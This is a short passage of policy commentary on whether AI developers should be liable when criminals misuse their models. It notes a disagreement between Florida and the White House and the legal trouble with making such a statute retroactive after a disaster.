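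Florida and the White House disagree on the question that matters most after an attack, which is whether a developer should be liable for what a criminal does with its model. Legislators are much more likely to settle this by statute after a disaster than before one. They could try to make the statute retroactive, but the developer would challenge it in court, and the families of the first victims would probably have to rely on whatever rules judges had already made.
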